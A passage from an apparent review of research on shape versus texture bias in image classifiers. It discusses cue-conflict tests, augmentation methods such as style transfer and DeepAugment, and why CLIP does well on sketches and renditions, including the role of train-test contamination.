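Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. When they tried a simpler conflict, a silhouette filled with another object's texture, the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how the images are made. It also depends on the training data. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on restyled photographs, so convolutional networks can learn to prefer shape.

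### Local contours and overall shape

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also filled silhouettes with the wrong texture, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The top choice of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, matched the shape for five of 40 images and the texture for four. By the formula above, its shape bias would be 56%, but it matched neither cue on 31 images. VGG-19 had to choose the exact class out of 1,000, which is much harder than choosing among 16.

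A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this result as showing that the networks classified by texture. The original figures are more mixed. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class on 23 of the 40 images. The shape's class had the higher probability on the other 17, which included 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to give texture less weight for man-made objects, since a sofa can have any pattern but leopards all have similar fur. This would fit the SketchTransfer results, where a network trained only on photographs did best on sketches of aeroplanes, trucks and ships.

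Baker and colleagues then removed the misleading textures. The table shows how often VGG-19 ranked the correct class among its top five for the same 40 contours, drawn in four ways.

| Type of image | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|
| Black silhouette on white | 20 of 40 |
| Red silhouette on white | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouette on black | 7 of 40 |
| Outline only | 3 of 40 |

VGG-19 must have used the contours to some extent, because nothing else distinguished one black silhouette from another. But missing texture can't explain why it did so much worse on the outlines, since the silhouettes had no texture either. Because the network gave answers such as "hook" and "safety pin", Baker and colleagues suggest that it may treat the line itself as the object. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of a separate set of 40 outlines, perhaps because the pictures resembled white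 envelopes with black writing.

Networks can be much better at recognising drawings that have more detail. Baker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks recognised 80–90% of coloured line drawings, about 70% of the same drawings without colour, and about 40% of their silhouettes.

To separate local contour from overall shape, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of six silhouettes, including a camel and a violin. This kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-19 still ranked the correct class in its top five for five of the six. People who saw the scrambled silhouettes for one second named only 23% of them correctly, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. In the reverse test, Baker and colleagues changed the local contour but kept the overall shape. People had no difficulty, but the network could no longer classify the objects accurately.

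They conclude that these networks use local pieces of contour but have no access to overall shape. The evidence supports the first claim well, but six scrambled images are too few to establish the second. VGG-19 also gave the correct class about twice the probability when the silhouettes were intact. It may have used the overall arrangement to some extent, or the cuts may have damaged a few useful curves.

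### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that cue-conflict images favour texture because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object. The texture also includes colour and pieces of contour, so a network that chooses "clock" may be responding to the curved edge of a clock face. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the shapes of objects, which may have pushed them towards shape.

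The texture bias was weaker on filled silhouettes, where the texture stays inside the object, and this gives some support to the objection about the background. The icons probably matter less, since people still favoured shape even when told not to.

A more basic objection is that a network's preference when two cues conflict doesn't show how much it needs either one in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 broad classes, and altered them in four ways:

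- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but mostly keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they turned the image grey.

Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written class names instead of icons. No one saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table shows relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

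| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
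| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced and almost three quarters when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about local contours. The same ResNet-50 design was much less vulnerable to shuffling when it was trained with modern methods, which alter the training images in more varied ways and train for longer. CLIP came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

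Burgert and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and shuffling lowered accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of them. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive repeating pattern. When they reduced two cues together in ordinary photographs, accuracy was highest when shape was kept, lower when texture was kept, and close to chance when colour was kept.

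The pattern was different for other types of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like repeated patterns from above. Medical networks depended more on colour, although this varied between datasets. This suggests that networks learn whichever cues work for their training images and have no fixed preference for texture.

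### Why the tests disagree

Burgert and colleagues weakened shape more than texture, so their comparison of the two is not fair. By their own measures, 6 × 6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape, while the bilateral filter left about half of the texture. Removing most of one cue will often harm performance more than removing half of another, even if the network depends on both equally.

Shuffling also adds new edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines on photographs without moving any pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the new edges caused part of the drop. The scoring rule also lowered the networks' results, because it counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Counting the most probable class instead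 raised the basic ResNet-50's score after 6 × 6 shuffling from 28% to 36%.

A similar study with different alterations got the opposite result. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, made a shape version of each photograph by smoothing away its texture while keeping the strong edges. For the texture version, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same photograph. ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50, recognised 84.8% of the texture versions but only 32.6% of the shape versions.

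If the images were 224 pixels wide, the cells averaged about 40 pixels across, close to the 37-pixel pieces in the 6 × 6 grid, so the size of the pieces can't explain the contradiction. The networks, photographs, scoring rules and shapes of the pieces all differed, and Heinert and colleagues probably removed much more texture. With so many differences, neither study can show which cue matters more to convolutional networks in general.

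Some of the dispute is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues say that a texture can contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a picture full of them. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of those bottles as local shape. A network that recognises a tortoise from the curved edges of a few plates on its shell could therefore count as relying on texture under the first definition and on local shape under the second.

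"Reliance" is also ambiguous. People kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. If a larger loss of accuracy means more reliance, people rely on local shape less than ResNet-50 does, even though they follow shape almost every time it conflicts with texture. These results are compatible because someone who prefers shape may still recognise a dog in a shuffled image by its fur or a single ear, while a network that prefers texture may fail when shuffling breaks up the patterns it uses.

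The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network relies on when both are present, and the suppression test measures how accurately it classifies images when one is weakened. A drawing may remove colour, shading and nearly all the texture at once, and add lines that no photograph contains. A smoothed photograph keeps its shading and about half its texture, so ResNet-50's 80% on smoothed photographs gives little reason to expect it to do well on drawings. But Burgert and colleagues' results make it less likely that ResNet-50 fails on drawings only because they lack texture.

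### Shape bias in newer models

Newer models tend to have a higher shape bias than the networks in the original study. On cue-conflict images, Heinert and colleagues measured a shape bias of 18.1% for ResNet-101, 34.8% for ConvNeXt L and 45.6% for RegNetY, all convolutional networks. They also found that vision transformers were less biased towards texture. They cite earlier reports that CLIP with a vision transformer has a high shape bias, and that image-text models have a higher shape bias than their image networks alone.

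*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) compared 624 ImageNet models and found that shape bias tended to rise with ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 0.45. One model, a large EfficientNet trained by a method called Noisy Student, had a shape bias above 60%, although its developers had not tried to increase it. In this method, one network learns from ImageNet and then labels a much larger set of images, and a second network learns from those images.

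Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found the reverse, a strong negative correlation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy. The two studies used different collections of models, which may explain the difference. Gavrikov and Keuper also question whether a strongly shape-biased model can do well on ImageNet without extra data, which the Noisy Student model had.

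### Shape bias and accuracy on renditions

If shape bias helps models recognize drawings, models with more of it should do better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than other models with the same accuracy on photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and accuracy on a group of tests whose images lack ImageNet's usual textures, but only among models without adversarial training. This is encouraging, but the correlation doesn't control for accuracy on photographs.

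Partial correlation is one way to do that. If $S$ is shape bias, $R$ accuracy on renditions and $A$ accuracy on ordinary photographs, the partial correlation is

$$r_{SR\cdot A}=\frac{r_{SR}-r_{SA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}$$

where $r_{SR}$ is the ordinary correlation between $S$ and $R$, and so on. Suppose $r_{SR}$ is 0.4 and $r_{RA}$ is 0.5, both invented values. If shape bias rises with ordinary accuracy, with $r_{SA}$ at 0.45, the partial correlation is only 0.23. If $r_{SA}$ is −0.45, it is 0.81. The two studies disagree about the sign of $r_{SA}$, so the same simple correlation could mean that shape bias hardly matters or that it matters a lot.

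Even a high partial correlation wouldn't show that shape bias causes better recognition. A model trained on web images may have a higher shape bias and also have seen more drawings, and the drawings alone could account for its higher score.

Changing a network's shape bias on purpose is a more direct test. According to research that Heinert and colleagues cite, adversarial training makes convolutional networks more shape-biased, yet it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R. Accuracy on photographs fell even more, so the network may still have done better on renditions than other networks that are equally accurate on photographs.

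Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters cover a wider area, a change meant to favour shape. They retrained only the last layer of each network for each dataset. The wider filters raised accuracy on 100 classes of TU-Berlin sketches from 54.5% to 57.6%, but lowered it on photographs of dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. A second method, which widened the area without changing the filters, lowered accuracy on both sketches and dogs.

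Sawada and colleagues don't report cue-conflict scores for these networks, so it isn't clear how much the networks' shape bias changed. The last layer was also trained on labelled sketches, which makes the task easier than recognising drawings after training only on photographs. Even with that help, the better of the two changes gained only about three points on sketches and lost more than 26 on dogs.

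## Whether style augmentation explains the gains

Changing the training photographs has worked better than widening a network's filters. Style augmentation adds restyled copies of the photographs, so an object's texture and colour predict its label less well. The usual explanation for its success is that a network which can't rely on texture has to learn shape instead.

### Restyling photographs as paintings

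Geirhos and colleagues restyled the whole of ImageNet to make a training set called Stylized-ImageNet. The procedure for each photograph was as follows:

1. Pick a random painting from a collection of 79,434.
2. Run the photograph and the painting through a network that detects visual features. Each filter produces a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each place in the picture.
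3. For each filter, rescale the photograph's map so that its average and spread match those of the painting's map.
4. Turn the rescaled maps back into a picture, and keep the photograph's original label.

If $X_i$ is the photograph's map for filter $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the painting's map has mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the new map is

$$\hat{X}_i=s_i\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+m_i$$

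Suppose a filter's response is 1 in half of the photograph and 3 in the other half, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the painting's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 3, restyling changes the 1s to 7 and the 3s to 13. The responses are now typical of the painting, but the stronger ones are still in the same places. This is why a restyled lemur usually keeps its outline while its fur turns into brushstrokes.

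Small patches contain much less information about the label after restyling. The BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested it on restyled ones. ResNet-50, which has no such limit, reached 79.0% on restyled images after training on them, and 82.6% on ordinary photographs without training on those. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on restyled ones.

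Training on restyled images alone, however, lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image gave 74.6%, and a final round on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%.

### Distorting photographs without using art

Other methods alter the look of photographs without borrowing anything from paintings. AugMix applies random combinations of simple edits, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of tones. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, produces stranger distortions by deliberately damaging a network that outputs pictures:

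1. Take a network that normally returns a picture much like the one it receives. Hendrycks and colleagues used one that compresses and reconstructs images, and another that increases their resolution.
2. Damage its weights, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
3. Pass a photograph through the damaged network, and also disturb the signals between its layers, for example by flipping them or reversing the sign of a random selection.
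4. Save the distorted picture with the original label.
5. Train the classifier on the original photographs and the distorted versions from both networks.

The table shows ResNet-50's error rates with each method. Speckle noise, the simplest, multiplies each pixel by a random number close to one.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-200 | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
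| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

AugMix, style transfer and DeepAugment score within about a point of one another on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues give no margins of error, so the order of the three may be due to chance. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave a much clearer improvement of 10.7 points. This is nearly the sum of their separate gains (6.1 and 5.0 points), so each method seems to contribute something that the other doesn't. Even with both, the network misclassified more than half of the renditions.

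Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a version of DeepAugment called Noise2Net, which uses a network with random weights and no training at all. Each of its four blocks changes its input $x$ to

$$x+\varepsilon f_\Theta(x)$$

where $f_\Theta$ is a small network with random parameters $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The parameters change with every batch of training images, so the classifier keeps seeing new distortions. Its error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, slightly lower than with style transfer or the original DeepAugment.

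Distortions from a random network, which contains no information about paintings, helped at least as much as 79,434 paintings did. This casts doubt on the idea that a classifier has to see artistic styles in training to improve on art. Hendrycks and colleagues take the gains from augmentation as support for the texture hypothesis, since these methods often distort texture. But the methods also change colour, contrast and fine detail, and we can't tell from the error rates which of these changes helped.

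### Penalising patches that give away the label

Wang and colleagues' method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation, discourages the network from using local detail without altering the photographs. It adds a small side classifier to one of the network's early layers. At each position, this classifier predicts the label from the features of that patch alone. If it correctly predicts "elephant" from a patch of wrinkled grey skin, training penalises the early layers.

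Let $g$ be the early layers, with parameters $\delta$, $f$ the later layers, with parameters $\theta$, and $h$ the side classifier, with parameters $\phi$. If there are $K$ positions and $g(x;\delta)_k$ is the list of features at position $k$, training alternates between two problems:

$$\min_{\delta,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(g(x;\delta);\theta),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(g(x;\delta)_k;\phi),y\big)\right]$$

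$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(g(x;\delta)_k;\phi),y\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor prediction and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the patch term. The second problem trains the side classifier to predict as well as possible. The first trains the whole network to classify the object, while the minus sign trains the early layers to make the side classifier fail. The network can do both only by combining information from several patches.

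On ImageNet-Sketch, the method raised AlexNet's accuracy from 12.0% to 13.1%. This small net gain combines larger gains and losses. The new version got 1,617 sketches right that the original had missed, but it missed 1,098 that the original had got right. Both versions got another 5,025 right.

Some of the corrected mistakes fit the idea that the original network relied on local detail. It had classified a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. Baker and colleagues' VGG-19 also misclassified outlines of other objects as hooks and safety pins. But the new version made new mistakes, such as classifying drawings of keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles. Wang and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. Adding extra data augmentation raised accuracy from 13.1% to 14.9%,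 a larger gain than the penalty itself produced.

The results on PACS look much better. Accuracy on held-out sketches was 54.0% for ordinary AlexNet, 62.6% with the basic method and 64.1% when the side classifier used the network's second layer instead of its first. PACS has only seven classes, and the network also trains on paintings and cartoons, so the penalty has less to correct than on ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues took the 54.0% from Li and colleagues' earlier paper, so part of the ten-point gain may come from differences in how the two groups trained the ordinary network. The second-layer version did slightly worse than the basic one on ImageNet-Sketch, so its lead on PACS may not carry over to other drawings.

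Wang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only PACS domain without colour. Colour is usually a local cue, so penalising local cues should help most on sketches. If this explanation is right, the network may have improved by relying less on colour, without learning much more about overall shape.

### Shape bias without robustness

Increasing a network's shape bias without style transfer can test whether shape is responsible for the gains. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, did this by training ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on edge maps, which are white outlines extracted from photographs. They used 20 ImageNet classes, then trained each network further on a mixture of ordinary photographs and the special images it had first been trained on. All the networks classified about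 87% of ordinary photographs correctly.

The researchers measured shape bias with 100 images whose shape and texture conflicted. They tested robustness on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and frost.

| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
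| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

A network trained with edge maps gave more shape answers than one trained with restyled photographs, but it was less accurate on corrupted photographs than a network trained only on ordinary photographs. The most robust network gave some of the fewest shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make networks robust and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product.

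This is good evidence about noise and blur but weaker evidence about drawings, because a blurred photograph keeps its colours and broad areas of light and dark, while a line drawing keeps little except the lines. Training on edge maps could be much more useful for line drawings. Mummadi and colleagues leave open whether shape bias helps on other kinds of test.

Another of their experiments suggests that restyling can help a network without teaching it to detect shape. They took a network trained only on photographs, kept all its filters fixed, and used restyled images to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift its feature maps. Its accuracy on restyled images rose from 42% to 68%, and its shape answers on a larger set of 400 conflicting images rose from 63 to 130. The filters must already have detected useful parts of shape, but the network had given them little weight. This fits the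 benefit of instance normalisation in SketchTransfer.

### Colour distortion and sketches

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on actual sketches. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, adding simple alterations one at a time and keeping the earlier ones. Standard training often uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of the photograph and cut off most of the object's outline. One of their changes raised this minimum to 64%.

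| Change, added to those above | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Altering more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

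Colour distortion accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches. The later changes raised the shape bias from 25.8% to 62.2% but added only the remaining 2.4 points. ImageNet-Sketch is in black and white, so a network that depends less on colour should do better on it even if it learns nothing new about shape.

The order of the changes may exaggerate the effect of colour. If Hermann and colleagues had started with blur, they might have attributed some of the same gain to it. The later changes also lowered accuracy on photographs by almost six points, while accuracy on sketches rose slightly. A stronger preference for shape may therefore have helped with sketches enough to offset a general loss of accuracy. The results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more shape bias means better recognition of drawings, but they don't show that shape bias is useless.

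### Changing the background

A network that relies on the surrounding water to recognize sea turtles might do better on renditions if it learned to ignore backgrounds, even if it never trained on restyled turtles.

Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) tested this in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, using self-supervised networks, which learn to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. The researchers used a separate program to find the main object in each photograph, then replaced everything around it with plain grey or the background of another photograph in a random share of the training images. Without this step, a network can match two versions of a turtle photograph from the water alone.

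Afterwards, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the networks' features, using ordinary ImageNet photographs and their labels. Background augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.1 to 5.8 points, depending on the method. The table shows the results of plain grey backgrounds for three self-supervised learning methods after full training.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Shape bias |
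|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 30.4% → 33.4% | 28.8% → 31.7% |
| BYOL | 34.4% → 40.2% | 27.6% → 29.8% |
| SwAV | 29.4% → 32.7% | 17.0% → 17.7% |

The gains are about as large as those from style transfer or AugMix, though the networks and training differ. Shape could still help explain them, because shape bias rose in all three cases, and Ryali and colleagues suggest that this may account for part of the improvement. But the size of the gains doesn't match the change in shape bias well. SwAV gained more than three points on renditions with almost no change in shape bias, while MoCo-v2 gained slightly less with a much larger change.

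BYOL's gain of 5.8 points is partly due to a weak baseline. Without background augmentation, its accuracy on renditions fell from 36.3% after 300 passes through the training data to 34.4% after 1,000. After 300 passes, grey backgrounds raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

It is also unclear whether the method would help an ordinary classifier. When Ryali and colleagues used it in training with labels, accuracy on ImageNet photographs rose from 76.4% to at most 76.6%. They suspect that the method helps mainly when a network learns by comparing images, because the network can then easily match them by their backgrounds.

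### French shopfronts

If augmentation taught networks a more abstract idea of what an object is, it should also help when objects differ in ways other than their surface. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise 20 kinds of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, in photographs from the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested it on photographs from France.

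| Training | Error in North America | Error in France |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% |

Errors roughly doubled in France regardless of the training method. Style transfer and DeepAugment made the network slightly worse in both places, and AugMix helped by only about a point. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difficulty to differences in architecture and shop design. None of the methods makes an American shop look French, so the network isn't trained on that kind of change.

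Augmentation also helped little on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 tends to misclassify. DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%, but on naturally blurry photographs they raised it from 41.3% to 48.3%. Blurry photographs, like many renditions, lack the fine detail of a sharp photograph. Reduced dependence on fine detail explains this pattern better than a general ability to abstract would.

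### When the augmentation method has already seen art

Style transfer makes renditions slightly more familiar, because Stylized-ImageNet contains the colours and brushwork of real paintings and ImageNet-R includes paintings. Some of the gain could therefore come from domain contamination. But Noise2Net achieved a similar gain without any art. Mummadi and colleagues also found that styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings, though again only for corruptions such as noise and blur.

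Contamination is a bigger problem when the extra training images come from a text-to-image model. The generator used in *PAPT++*, for example, learned from captioned images, and large collections of these usually include many drawings labeled with what they show.

A generator like this can add much more than a new surface style. When prompted for a cartoon spider, it may produce one with a smile and oversized eyes because it was trained on cartoons that show spiders that way. A classifier trained on its output learns this convention indirectly, even if the classifier's own labelled images are all photographs. A higher score on cartoons would then be weak evidence of transfer from photographs. A fairer test would use a generator trained only on photographs, or compare classes according to whether the generator's training data included drawings of them.

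Augmentation without such a generator has so far produced much smaller gains than training on web images. DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R by 9.6 points, to 47.9%. Training the model first on Instagram images lowered the error by 33.3 points.

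## Whether scale or drawings in the training data explain the gains

The large gain from pretraining ResNeXt-101 on Instagram could come from the number of images or from the art among them. Researchers often attribute such gains to scale, which can mean a larger network, more photographs or a wider variety of images. These three changes have had very different effects on how well models recognize renditions.

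### Larger networks and more photographs

Larger networks do somewhat better on ImageNet-R even when they are trained on the same photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-50, with 25.5 million parameters, had an error of 63.9%, while ResNet-152, with 60 million, had an error of 58.7%. ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101, with 25 million and 88 million parameters, had errors of 62.3% and 57.5%. In each pair, the larger network's error was about five points lower. AugMix or style transfer reduced ResNet-50's error by roughly as much without making it larger.

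More photographs helped much less. ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet around ten times larger, has about 14 million labelled images in roughly 21,000 classes. Pretraining ResNet-50 on it lowered the network's error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points, to 62.8%. Error on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-200 fell almost as much, by 0.9 points. ResNet-50 may be too small to make full use of 14 million images, so a larger network might have gained more.

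### CLIP's scores on renditions

In 2021 CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, raised scores on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch much more than a larger network or more photographs had. The table compares ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that cuts images into 16-pixel patches. The CLIP scores come from Li, Liu and colleagues' *From Points to Clouds* (2025), and the ResNet-50 scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Hermann and colleagues.

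| Test | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.4% | 46.2% |

CLIP was about ten points worse than ResNet-50 on photographs but twice as accurate on renditions. Few standard classifiers come close to this combination, because accuracy on renditions usually rises with accuracy on photographs.

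Adapting this version of CLIP has since added only a few points to its scores. Li and colleagues compared six methods that adapt it with 16 labelled photographs per ImageNet class, mostly by learning better captions while leaving the network unchanged. The best of them scored 77.8% on ImageNet-R and 49.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of CLIP's ability on renditions must therefore come from its original training.

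### Images, captions or training method

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in many ways, and its scores alone can't show which difference matters. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of captions in training, the wording of captions at test time, and the contrastive training method, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They compared models by effective robustness, which measures how much better a model does on renditions than expected from its accuracy on photographs.

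Earlier research had ruled out the number of training images as the explanation for the gains. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted tests together, and effective robustness stays about the same.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, as in CLIP, and another with the same type of image network on the photographs and their class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness. Starting with the text half of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

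These networks were weak, which limits what the comparison can show about drawings. With the fullest captions, the caption-trained network correctly classified 31.5% of ImageNet photographs, 10.9% of ImageNet-R images and 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch images, so a small benefit of captions for sketches would have been hard to detect.

A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on it reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. Fang and colleagues then trained a network on the images alone and taught it class names using 1.7 million of them, which they labelled by searching each title and description for the name of an ImageNet class. This network came close to CLIP without any language model, reaching 35.7% on ImageNet and averaging 18.8% on the shifted tests. Both networks had more effective robustness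 than networks trained on ImageNet.

The last two causes also made little difference. Some of the more than one hundred combinations of captions and class names raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs gave little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust almost entirely because of the kinds of images it was trained on. The role of captions isn't completely settled, though. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which detailed captions seemed to help.

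Even if the images are responsible, this result doesn't show why they help. YFCC-15M may have helped because its photographs are more varied than ImageNet's, or because it includes drawings and paintings. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R mainly from Flickr, which is also the source of YFCC-15M, so a model trained on YFCC-15M may have seen similar art, or even some of the test images.

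Drawings in the training data can't explain all of CLIP's robustness, though. Most ImageNet models score about 12 points lower on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set than on the original ImageNet test, while CLIP models score only about six points lower. Both tests consist almost entirely of photographs, so familiarity with art could hardly explain the difference.

### Removing images that resemble the test

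The simplest way for web images to inflate a score is by including the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's own test photographs, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

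A training image can also help if it isn't a duplicate, so the researchers measured how closely images resemble each other in content and style. They used a trained CLIP model to turn every image into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between lists. CLIP got 69% of sketches right when the training data contained a duplicate, but 35% when the closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38.

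A clear, conventional sketch of a cat has many lookalikes on the web and is also easier to recognise than an odd one, so the similar images may not have caused the higher accuracy. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the lookalikes from the training data and trained CLIP again.

They wanted each test image to be no closer to the web images than it already was to ImageNet. For a test image $t_i$ and ImageNet's training set $D_S$, the highest similarity is

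$$s_i(D_S)=\max_{x\in D_S}s(t_i,x)$$

They removed every web image $x$ that was more similar to at least one test image $t_i$ than any ImageNet picture was, that is, every $x$ with $s(t_i,x)>s_i(D_S)$ for some $t_i$. For example, if the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a teapot had a similarity of 0.6 to it, they removed every web image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch.

The researchers started with LAION-200M, a version of the LAION collection without most of its duplicates. They then removed the images that matched or closely resembled those in six ImageNet-based tests, about 12 million of the 200 million. CLIP trained on the remaining images was less accurate on some tests, but its overall performance remained high. Test images and their close lookalikes therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

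The same study gives another reason to doubt that the number of images matters most. CLIP kept its full accuracy on the ImageNet-based tests when the researchers trained it on only 100 million images from LAION-400M, a quarter of the collection. However, they chose those images for their resemblance to the tests, so someone who didn't know the tests in advance couldn't have made the same selection.

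### Sorting web images into photographs and renditions

Removing lookalikes doesn't eliminate domain contamination, because many drawings don't resemble any test image closely enough to be removed. So in a 2024 follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove all renditions, whether or not they resembled a test image.

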